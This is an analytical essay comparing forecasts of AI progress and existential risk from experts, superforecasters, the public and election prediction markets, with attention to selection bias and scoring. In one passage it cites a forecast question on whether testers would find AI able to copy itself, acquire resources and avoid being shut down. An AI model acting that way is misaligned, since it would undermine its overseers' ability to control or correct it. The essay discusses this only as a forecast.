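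In a randomised experiment on questions with checkable answers, forecasters using reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those scored in the ordinary way, against real outcomes. Both groups were more accurate than a control group with no reward for accuracy. Reciprocal scoring can therefore motivate as much effort as ordinary scoring. It cannot correct a shared error, because a forecaster who notices the error still earns more by predicting that others will make it. Karger and colleagues argue that people with strong track records will not expect one another to be biased. This was less plausible in the tournament, where experts and superforecasters openly disagreed. The organisers reduced the problem by collecting each person's own forecast separately from their predictions of what others would forecast. Bonuses went to those who predicted others well and also wrote persuasive explanations.

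Reciprocal scoring makes the choice of participants even more important, because the group supplies both the forecasts and the standard for judging them. If the organisers had recruited twice as many experts from the effective altruism movement, the median that participants had to predict would probably have been higher, and different people would have scored well.

The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. For extinction caused by AI by 2100, the median among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. This pattern may not be evidence for the lower figures, because it could arise without any insight into AI. If the other group's median were 1% and everyone assumed that others thought as they did, someone who believed 0.5% would miss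 that median by half a percentage point, while someone who believed 10% would miss it by nine points.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, reports something like this pattern. People who strongly believed in AI risk overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts would be. Their own forecasts were extreme on long-range questions but not on short-range ones. The paper suggests that people look for evidence to confirm their views when no result that could embarrass them is due soon. But a person who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it far exceeds human abilities would also give ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100.

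### The two answers

Karger gave the main results in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. "Catastrophe" here means the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% (AI experts) | 2% |
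| Extinction caused by AI | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% (nuclear experts) | 0.07% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% (all experts) | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% (all experts) | 1% |

The experts' greater alarm did not extend to asteroids and other causes of extinction outside human control, whose rates can be estimated from the historical record. Both groups put the probability of extinction from these causes at about 0.004%. They also largely agreed about what AI would be able to do. The experts expected an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, in 2046, and the superforecasters in 2060.

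AI experts and superforecasters disagreed about the consequences of AI. The experts gave a 25% chance that world economic output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that superforecasters had more confidence in regulation and in people's willingness not to use risky systems.

Very small probabilities are hard to elicit. When the same team asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as odds instead of a percentage, the answers were six orders of magnitude lower. Nobody knows how far this effect extends to experts and superforecasters.

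### Who goes into AI risk work

One explanation of the gap is that people go into AI risk work because they already think the risk is high, in which case the experts' median partly reflects what drew them to the subject. Dropout may have added to the effect. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement points out that 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suggests that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. Losing half the group could move the median a long way. Participants gave forecasts before any discussion, so the organisers could test this by comparing the first forecasts of the people who left and the people who stayed.

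Sorting by prior belief can produce a large gap between the estimates of two groups that know the same things. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 equally informed people put the risk at 10% and the other 800 put it at 1%. If 60 of the first group and 16 of the second take jobs in AI risk, the median estimate is 10% among those 76 people and 1% among the remaining 924.

Alternatively, people may become worried by learning about the subject. In his survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field takes the link between familiarity and worry as a sign that knowledge affects how people assess the risk, but the same link would appear if worried people were more inclined to read about safety. The absence of such a link in Kestin and Soares's Harvard audience suggests that selection alone can account for much of the worry. Neither survey followed people over time to see whether the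 worry or the reading came first.

Defenders of the experts reply that selection also affects the superforecasters. A good forecaster who comes to believe that AI has, say, a 10% chance of killing everyone may well give up forecasting elections to work on AI safety, leaving behind the generalists who were not persuaded. This is plausible, but it probably explains little of the gap. Suppose that one in ten superforecasters had left for this reason, and that all of them had higher estimates than anyone who stayed. Putting them back would move the median up by only five places in a ranking of the 89 who took part. Similarly, in the example with 1,000 people, sorting raises the average from 2.8% to 8.1% in AI risk work but lowers it only to 2.4% among everyone else, because a small field can draw most of its members from an unusual minority without changing the larger group much.

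Selection bias is therefore a greater concern for the experts. Yet their median for extinction, 3%, is lower than the 5% that AI Impacts found among authors at machine-learning conferences, few of whom have a particular interest in existential risk. AI Impacts also counted permanent disempowerment, so the two groups may hold similar views. Either way, recruiting heavily from the effective altruism movement did not push the experts' median visibly above that of the wider profession.

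### Which good forecasters?

The tournament's superforecasters are only some of the forecasters with good records, though people often summarize the results as showing that good forecasters think the risk from AI is low. Samotsvety, a small forecasting group that has done very well in competitions, published much higher estimates of AI risk than the superforecasters' in September 2022, while the tournament was still running. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement looked at the forecasters whom Scott Alexander, the author of Astral Codex Ten, had picked out for strong results in his annual contest. The commenter reported that Samotsvety, the forecasting site Metaculus and the forecaster Peter Wildeford all gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster.

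The commenter concedes that the sample is tiny and that community ties may explain the pattern. Samotsvety's questions also used different definitions from the tournament's, so the size of the gap is hard to judge. Samotsvety's members may have spent longer on the subject and know more about the technology. Or they may have chosen to forecast AI risk because they already took it seriously, in which case they are no more neutral than the experts.

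Being in the superforecaster group did not guarantee that a participant gave a low estimate or had passed a strict test of skill. One participant whom the organisers apparently counted as a superforecaster later said that he wasn't really one, and another suspected that the selection had not been very strict. People earn the title mostly by forecasting political and economic questions that resolve within two years. A different test of forecasting skill would select different people, who might answer differently on AI.

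### Twenty-two people who disagreed

The Forecasting Research Institute followed the tournament with a smaller, eight-week project in April and May 2023, this time choosing participants for their opinions. Eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, worked with eleven "concerned" experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and other members of the effective altruism community. In its summary of the report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse in which population or economic output stays extremely low for at least a million years.

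The sceptics' initial median probability that AI would cause such a catastrophe by 2100 was 0.10%, and the concerned group's was 25%. After reading, written debate and video calls, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Some of the decreases in the concerned group had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Three of the six members who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

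The institute examined four possible reasons for the lack of agreement. The first was that people had not engaged properly, and the institute found moderate evidence against it. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

A second possibility was that the groups expected different things in the next few years. To test this, participants looked for cruxes, questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. For example, someone whose estimate for 2100 is 25% might give an event a 20% chance and expect to drop to 6.2% if it happened. To be consistent, they must also expect to rise to 29.7% if it didn't, because the two estimates, weighted by the probability of each outcome, have to average 25%.

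One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance and said such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. For the median pair of participants, the institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

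The evidence better supported the other two explanations, different long-term expectations and different views of the world. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, which included extinction, a halving of the population and a severe fall in human well-being.

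The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, and put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. Weeks of discussion do not settle differences like these, so whoever recruits a mixed panel largely decides its median. In a panel of six sceptics and five concerned participants from this project, the median would be a sceptic's estimate. Replacing one sceptic with a concerned participant would make the median a concerned participant's estimate, perhaps many times higher.

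### Scoring the short-run forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved, out of a total of 172 that apparently counts each date and part of a question separately. The Forecasting Research Institute published the scores in September 2025 and summarised them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

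On AI, both groups had underestimated progress, and the superforecasters had done so by more.

| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
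| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters made up for this with more accurate forecasts on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, while the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected almost twice as much direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air as the superforecasters did, and both forecasts were far too high. In both fields the experts expected faster technological progress, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The two groups' similar overall accuracy therefore hides a difference on AI, the risk they disagree about most.

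Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of current trends. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur, or quantities that move slowly. Someone who assumes the world rarely changes will do well on such questions, whether or not that assumption holds for AI over the rest of the century.

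### From short-run accuracy to long-run risk

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved short-run questions with their estimates of long-run risks, and found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. The more accurate participants were not clearly more or less worried than the others. The scores therefore don't support the common argument that people should believe the superforecasters' low figure for extinction because superforecasters are more accurate, nor do they support the experts' higher figure.

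However, the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship. A score from at most 38 questions contains a lot of luck, and luck pulls a correlation towards zero:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting skill)

If that share were a quarter, a true correlation of 0.3 would be measured as about 0.15. With 169 participants, a correlation has to be about that large to be unlikely to arise by chance, and the real threshold is higher because not everyone answered every question.

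The experts had given each of the four AI results between 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters' probability. These results are far from independent, since the same improvements in language models lie behind all of them. If they amount to one surprise, they favour the experts' view of AI progress by about two or three to one, compared with about 65 to 1 if they were independent and the ratios could be multiplied. Even the lower figure is a reason to trust the experts more on the speed of AI progress.

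But different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain only part of the disagreement about extinction. In a separate survey, the organisers asked superforecasters to suppose that artificial general intelligence or comparably transformative AI arrived by 2070. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, still a third of the AI experts' 3%. The rest of the gap concerns what very capable AI systems would do and how societies would respond, and benchmark scores provide little evidence about either.

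The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by nine to one on that question. It would also bring forward the period in which the two groups disagree about the danger, though both put the chance of extinction by 2030 very low.

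## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: experts, superforecasters and the public on the same questions

The 2022 tournament collected its forecasts before the release of ChatGPT, and many of its questions resolve only in 2030. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began putting five or six new questions to a standing panel about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results that November. The panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 staff of policy organisations and think tanks. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public also answer the same questions.

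Everyone sees the same wording, background figures and resolution rules, so differences between the groups cannot come from differently worded questions, as they can when comparing separate surveys. But Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the shared background makes people's forecasts less independent.

### Who accepted the invitation

The organisers wanted the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. They invited the most-cited authors in AI, with a separate list for younger researchers, and the lead authors of top-rated conference papers. They chose economists for much-cited work on technology and growth, or for membership of a well-known panel of US economists. The industry invitees had helped build leading AI models or were technical staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million. The policy group came mostly from think tanks that work on AI. The organisers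 also let invitees recommend others, and asked them to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with.

| Field | Invited | Joined | Share who joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| All four | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

The total of 339 is higher, presumably because it includes people who joined on a recommendation. The organisers also regrouped members by current job, which moved some people invited as academics into the industry group.

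The panel's 7% acceptance rate is less than half the response rate of the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The panel offers experts $2,000 for a full year, but it also requires much more work. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first and the second.

The organisers could compare invitees and respondents by their ties to effective altruism, which are closer to a measure of opinion than age or citations are. They defined ties broadly, to include anyone who works on AI safety or whose employer has had funding from the movement. About 14% of invitees had such ties, compared with 28% of those who answered the first survey, so people with ties joined at roughly 2.4 times the rate of everyone else. That is a little below the factor of three that Paul Christiano assumed for worried researchers in the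 AI Impacts survey, though ties to effective altruism are only a rough guide to worry. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents, so they joined at about 40% of the rate of others.

Murphy and colleagues then reweighted the experts to match the invitees on both traits, and on age, experience, sex, education and continent. The typical forecast did not change, and the largest change was 0.38 standard deviations of the experts' answers.

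This is good evidence that the over-representation of effective altruists did not distort the panel's forecasts of AI progress and use, the subjects of the first three surveys. The same may not be true of forecasts about catastrophe, where people with ties to the movement probably differ more from other experts. For example, if they put a risk at 20% on average and everyone else put it at 3%, the unweighted mean would be 7.8%, and reweighting would lower it to 5.4%.

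### The public group

The organisers recruited the public group from an online platform where people do surveys for pay. They invited about 2,600 people who had already worked hard on the institute's earlier projects, some of which ran for several weeks. The first respondents included too few Republicans over 50 and too few people without a college degree, so the organisers looked for more of both. They then weighted the answers to match the US population on age, sex, race, income, education and party.

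The weighted group therefore has about the right share of, say, older Republicans, but they are people who take part in online research and were willing to spend half an hour on a forecasting survey for $8. They are probably more comfortable with percentages than other older Republicans and may use AI more, and the weights don't adjust for either trait. This selection is a bigger problem for measuring what Americans think than for forecasting, where practice and effort should help.

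The organisers checked whether poor forecasters were skewing the public's answers in one direction. They had earlier accuracy scores for 832 participants, based on 24 short-run questions on topics such as temperatures and share prices. The more accurate half expected less AI progress than the other half on 28% of forecasts, more on 22%, and about the same on the rest. So careless or unskilled respondents do not fully explain the public's expectations.

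### What each group expects

Across 68 forecasts in the first three surveys, the public expected less progress than the experts on 71% and more on 21%. The typical gap is modest. A randomly chosen expert would predict faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time, ignoring ties. Superforecasters were closer to the experts. They did not differ detectably from them on 69% of forecasts and predicted slower progress on 26%.

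The eighth survey, from April and May 2026, asked about longer-term change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results, which appear here with two questions from 2025.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars in 2030 (asked in 2025) | 20% | 8% | 12% |
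| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 that comes from drugs AI discovered (asked in 2025) | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| Year when AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success (asked in 2026) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Average expected impact of AI by 2040, on a scale up to 10 (asked in 2026) | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Share expecting a positive effect on the US over 20 years (asked in 2026) | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

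The impact scale comes from the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 is comparable to electricity, level 9 to agriculture, and level 10 to the rise of humans. The organisers had asked the same question in the summer of 2025, so they could track how individuals' answers changed. Over nine months the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39, the experts' by 0.20 and the public's by 0.07.

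Superforecasters are the most cautious group on some questions but not others. They gave the lowest forecast for driverless cars but the highest for drugs, and by 2026 their forecast date for AI handling long software tasks was two years earlier than the experts'. The common description of superforecasters as sceptical and experts as enthusiastic fits 2022 better than 2026.

### A forecast of the panel's own vote

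The first survey described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. Murphy and colleagues first reported, incorrectly, that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance, and this was one of the most quoted results from the launch.

The question actually asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 (LEAP is the panel's acronym), so the answer is a predicted share of votes. Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the problem, and titotal worked through the consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

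Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to choose it mistakenly if it does not. Her best prediction of the vote is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%, six points above her own probability. Someone who thought rapid progress impossible might still answer 10%. Since the survey did not ask how people expected the panel to vote in each case, we cannot convert the 23% into a probability of rapid progress.

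After titotal contacted them, the organisers corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Some respondents probably made the same mistake, and one superforecaster said he did. The question took up three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, so it was easy to lose track of what was being asked.

The organisers asked in this way because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts against them. They also pointed out that the error did not affect the report's five main findings. titotal accepts both points but thinks the survey should also have asked for people's own probabilities, even though no one could score them.

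When the panel's vote settles a question, who is on the panel affects the outcome as well as the forecasts. If members who expect fast progress leave before 2030, the vote for "rapid" will fall even if nothing about AI has changed.

The 2026 survey took a similar approach to artificial general intelligence, but this time asked for a probability. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that such a system existed. The organisers defined it as a commercially available AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts' median date was 2050, assuming the panel does reach that verdict before 2100. Without that assumption, the chance is about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 50%) and reaches 50% in the late 2050s. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

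### Industry staff and other experts

People often assume that employees of AI companies expect faster progress than outsiders do. Possible reasons include that they have a financial interest in their employers' success, that they know about unreleased systems, and that they chose the job because they already expected AI to advance quickly.

The panel shows little difference between professions. Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of professions on all 68 forecasts, which made 408 tests. They found a statistically significant difference in 32, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 20. Each test has low statistical power because it compares groups of about 60 to 120 people. Even so, if industry staff had differed from the other professions by as much as experts differ from the public, about 75 of the 204 tests involving industry staff should have been significant.

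There is probably no large, general gap between the industry staff on the panel and its other experts. This may not hold for the industry as a whole, since fewer than one in 25 of those invited took part. Only 20 of the 76 industry staff work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, too few to tell whether people at the leading companies think differently. Some panellists also skip questions on which they have inside information, which is proper but removes the forecasts that such information would have changed most.

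Subject to these limits, the results are evidence that neither interest nor information strongly influenced the panel's answers. Either one should make a company engineer's forecasts differ from an economics professor's, but no such difference was visible. Yet the experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. Differences between people accounted for 51% of the variation in the experts' forecasts, and each person's own uncertainty for the other 49%.

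A general outlook on how quickly technology changes the world fits this pattern better, because people within one profession can differ in outlook. The experts' written reasons also suggest this, since experts who knew the same recent history judged it differently. One saw nothing in the two and a half years since ChatGPT to justify expecting rapid progress over the next five, while another called the progress of the previous three years "qualitatively immense".

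The leaders of AI companies, however, predicted much faster progress than the panel. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted systems better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Leaders have a stronger financial interest than their staff, better information and probably a more optimistic outlook, since people who doubt that AI will advance quickly rarely start companies to build it. Their statements alone cannot show which of these matters most, but comparing them with results can at least show whether financial interest made their predictions badly wrong.

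### Todd's scoring

In October 2026 Todd, who had joined the panel in August 2025, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, that experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. His evidence includes two benchmarks, a measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, and company revenue.

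| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | Median expert: 75% by the end of 2030. Public: 50%. Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | Median expert: 14% in 2026. Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI completes with 80% success | For the end of 2026, experts: 3.4 hours. Superforecasters: 3.5. Public: 3. Todd: 6 | 3.1 hours by early May 2026 |
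| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

METR measures task length by how long a skilled person would need. Annualised revenue is the current rate of revenue scaled up to a full year.

The organisers have also compared some of the panel's forecasts with results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress on LiveCodeBench Pro. Experts had expected a score of 33% by the end of 2030, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A commenter pointed out that 33% meant five problems out of 15, so a single problem would change the score by almost seven points. Todd's higher figure of 53% is stronger evidence that the forecasts were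 too low.

Both sources support the conclusion that the panel expected too little progress on these measures. The ranking of the groups is less certain. The public did worst where the table allows a comparison, but the three groups' forecasts for METR's time horizon were within half an hour of one another, with the superforecasters' slightly higher than the experts'. The 2022 tournament remains the clearest case of superforecasters doing worse than experts on AI.

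The evidence about company leaders is even looser, partly because they did not answer the panel's questions. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months happened in six to 18, or up to three times as long as promised. The experts' error on FrontierMath was larger and in the other direction, since AI passed the score they expected at the end of 2030 in less than a quarter of the time. But many of the leaders' claims are too vague to score. For example, Elon Musk predicted in December 2024 that AI would probably surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, and there is no agreed way to determine whether it did. Anyone scoring the leaders' record has to decide which claims to include and what counts as success.

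Forecasters who expected little change were right on some subjects. Most predicted no large effect on employment or economic output by late 2026, and Todd agrees that there has been none. *AI 2027*, a scenario of especially fast progress, was too low on revenue but too fast overall. It projected that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion, but events overall have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

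### A self-selected group that did well

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, invited forecasts for 2025 through its newsletter and posts on X, and did not try to recruit a balanced sample. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scored the 421 responses. About three quarters of respondents had worked or studied in AI, mostly for five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three quarters saw a more than 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

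| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
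| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey, so some respondents started from a much higher figure. Even so, the median forecast was almost exactly right. Todd's August 2025 forecast was more optimistic than most of the panel's, but he expected only 32% by the end of 2026, which was less than the self-selected group had expected a year earlier.

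The group did much worse on public concern, expecting it to rise about fivefold when it rose by about half. In the 2022 tournament, people who strongly believed in AI risk also overestimated other participants' forecasts. People worried about AI may judge AI well but misjudge how many others share their worry. A representative poll could have measured public concern directly, but it could not have predicted AI's score on FrontierMath.

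### Does an unrepresentative group forecast better?

Todd ranks superforecasters and the weighted public lowest. Superforecasters are among the most carefully selected people on the panel, and the weighted public is the closest to a cross-section of the country, so being unrepresentative did not in itself make a group better at forecasting AI. The groups that did better were unusual in expecting fast progress or in knowing more about AI.

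As with the 2022 tournament's AI questions, the apparent successes share one cause, because better language models raised both revenue and test scores. Suppose two groups have no special insight, and one always forecasts fast progress while the other always forecasts slow progress. If fast and slow periods are equally likely and four measures always move together, the first group wins on all four half the time, compared with one time in 16 if the measures were independent. Four wins from one fast period are therefore weak evidence of skill.

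When progress is rapid, forecasters who expected it score well, whether they expected it from good judgement or habitual optimism. Telling the two apart would require a period of slow progress, and there has not been one in the last two years. In the 2022 tournament, slow progress in climate technology did count against the more optimistic experts.

Among Epoch AI's self-selected respondents, those who expected machines to surpass people at every task before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores for the next year than those who expected it later. The respondents with later dates were slightly more accurate, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

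Todd attributes his own errors more to method. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also misread how benchmark scores rise. On a test where progress is exponential at low scores, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so small early gains can come just before very large ones. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate. Forecasters of any background could make the same corrections.

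None of the measures Todd scored is about harm. In the panel's ninth survey, from May and June 2026, the organisers asked about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. An expert with those estimates therefore has reason to raise their overall estimate, by up to five times, on evidence of fast progress. But such evidence does not show whether 10% is the right figure for a world of rapid progress. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy was not clearly related to estimates of long-run risk.

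Epoch AI's survey provides the closest thing to a scored forecast of danger. Respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, and OpenAI did so. Even from a group this worried about AI, the forecast was, if anything, too low. However, the rating concerns how much a model could help someone build a weapon, and a model could have that ability without anyone coming to harm.

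### What the public added

The public sample has not improved the panel's accuracy on the results available so far. Combining two groups' forecasts helps most when the truth lies between them. On FrontierMath, the experts expected 75% by the end of 2030 and the public 50%, but AI reached 94% four years before that date. The average of the two medians, 62.5%, is further from that score than the experts' forecast alone. On METR's time horizon, AI had passed the public's forecast for the end of 2026 by early May, so including the public would again have lowered an estimate that AI was already close to passing.

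The public may still prove more accurate on other questions that remain open, such as those about driverless cars or drugs, but its poor scores in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament are a reason to doubt this.

The public's answers are more useful as a record of what people outside the field expect. In the ninth survey, the public gave a 35% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050, while the experts gave 62% and the superforecasters 70%. Yet the public was the least likely to expect AI to have a positive effect on the country, so its gloomier view does not seem to come from expecting more such disasters. In the eighth survey, 39% of the public thought AI would make people worse at making difficult decisions, and two thirds thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships.

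## Election markets as a test of whether unrepresentative traders distort prices

Prediction markets give more weight to people who stake more money, and anyone who spots a wrong price can profit by correcting it. An unrepresentative group of traders might therefore produce an accurate price. Elections are a good test of this because the electorate's age, sex and politics are known, the result comes on a fixed date, and other forecasters publish probabilities for the same races.

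Crane and Strumpf ran the most direct test so far. They used anonymised records of the election trades on Kalshi from 4 October 2024, when the exchange first listed election contracts, to election day on 5 November. Traders bought $338 million of contracts in that month.

### The 2024 criticism

Throughout the autumn of 2024, prediction markets put Donald Trump's chance of winning 5 to 10 percentage points above the leading poll-based models. Many commentators blamed the traders. One analysis pointed out that twice as many men as women hold cryptocurrency and that men favoured Trump, and concluded that the traders on Polymarket, an offshore exchange that uses cryptocurrency, did not represent the electorate. After Trump won, the campaign group Better Markets still objected that bettors "are not and never will be a statistically valid sample of likely voters".

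The critics were right that the traders did not resemble the electorate. On Kalshi, 86% of traders were men, and men supplied 97% of the money. Half of the traders there were under 30, compared with a fifth of voting-age citizens.

But the traders' home areas leaned the other way. The average American lived in a zip code that gave Trump 49.3% of the two-party vote. The average trader lived in one that gave him 44.8%, or 27.7% when Crane and Strumpf weighted traders by the amount of money they traded. They call the difference between traders and the population the selection gap. It was 4.5 percentage points unweighted and 21.6 points weighted.

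These figures allow a rough check on whether people bet on the candidate they prefer. Republican positions drew 60% of the money. That share would have been about 53% if traders had bet the way Americans of their age and sex voted, and about 28% if they had bet the way their neighbours voted.

### How accurate the prices were

Crane and Strumpf calculated a Brier score for each forecaster on each day of the final month and averaged the results (lower is better).

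| Forecaster | Presidency, national | Seven battleground states | Nineteen Senate races | House districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | 0.229 (16 districts) |
| Betfair, a British betting exchange | 0.176 | 0.191 | – | – |
| UK bookmakers | 0.179 | 0.195 | – | – |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 (24 districts) |
| PredictIt | 0.219 | – | – | – |
| Silver Bulletin (poll-based) | 0.241 | – | – | – |
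| The Economist (poll-based) | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |
| FiveThirtyEight (poll-based) | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 (24 districts) |

Every market beat every model in the national race. PredictIt, which limits each trader to $850 per contract, did worse than the other markets.

The national scores are weak evidence because they all depend on one result. Over the month, the markets without PredictIt's limit gave Trump an average chance of 57% to 60%, and the models gave him 50% or 51%. Because he won, a higher probability earned a better score, whether it came from insight or from traders' enthusiasm for him. His victory was only 1.14 times as likely under a true probability of 57% as under one of 50%. Trump also won all seven battleground states, but for many of the same reasons, so those results are not seven independent tests. The Senate races were more varied, and Kalshi and FiveThirtyEight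 scored almost the same on them.

Crane and Strumpf also tested whether a trader could have made money by using a model's forecasts to bet against Kalshi's prices. Each day, the trader would buy one contract on whichever side was underpriced according to the model. A trader using FiveThirtyEight's model would have lost 92 cents per dollar on the national race, but gained 5 cents on the Senate races and 58 cents on the House districts.

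FiveThirtyEight's model clearly outperformed Kalshi's prices only in the House races, where the prices were more accurate in just four of 24 districts. Kalshi opened these district contracts six days before the election, and they attracted $236,000 in total, less than a thousandth of the money traded on its election contracts. With so little money in the market, a trader who spotted a bad price could earn very little by correcting it. The prices' weaker accuracy in these races fits the theory that incentives make prices accurate, but six days of trading on 24 districts is too little evidence to rule out bad luck.

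### The marginal trader

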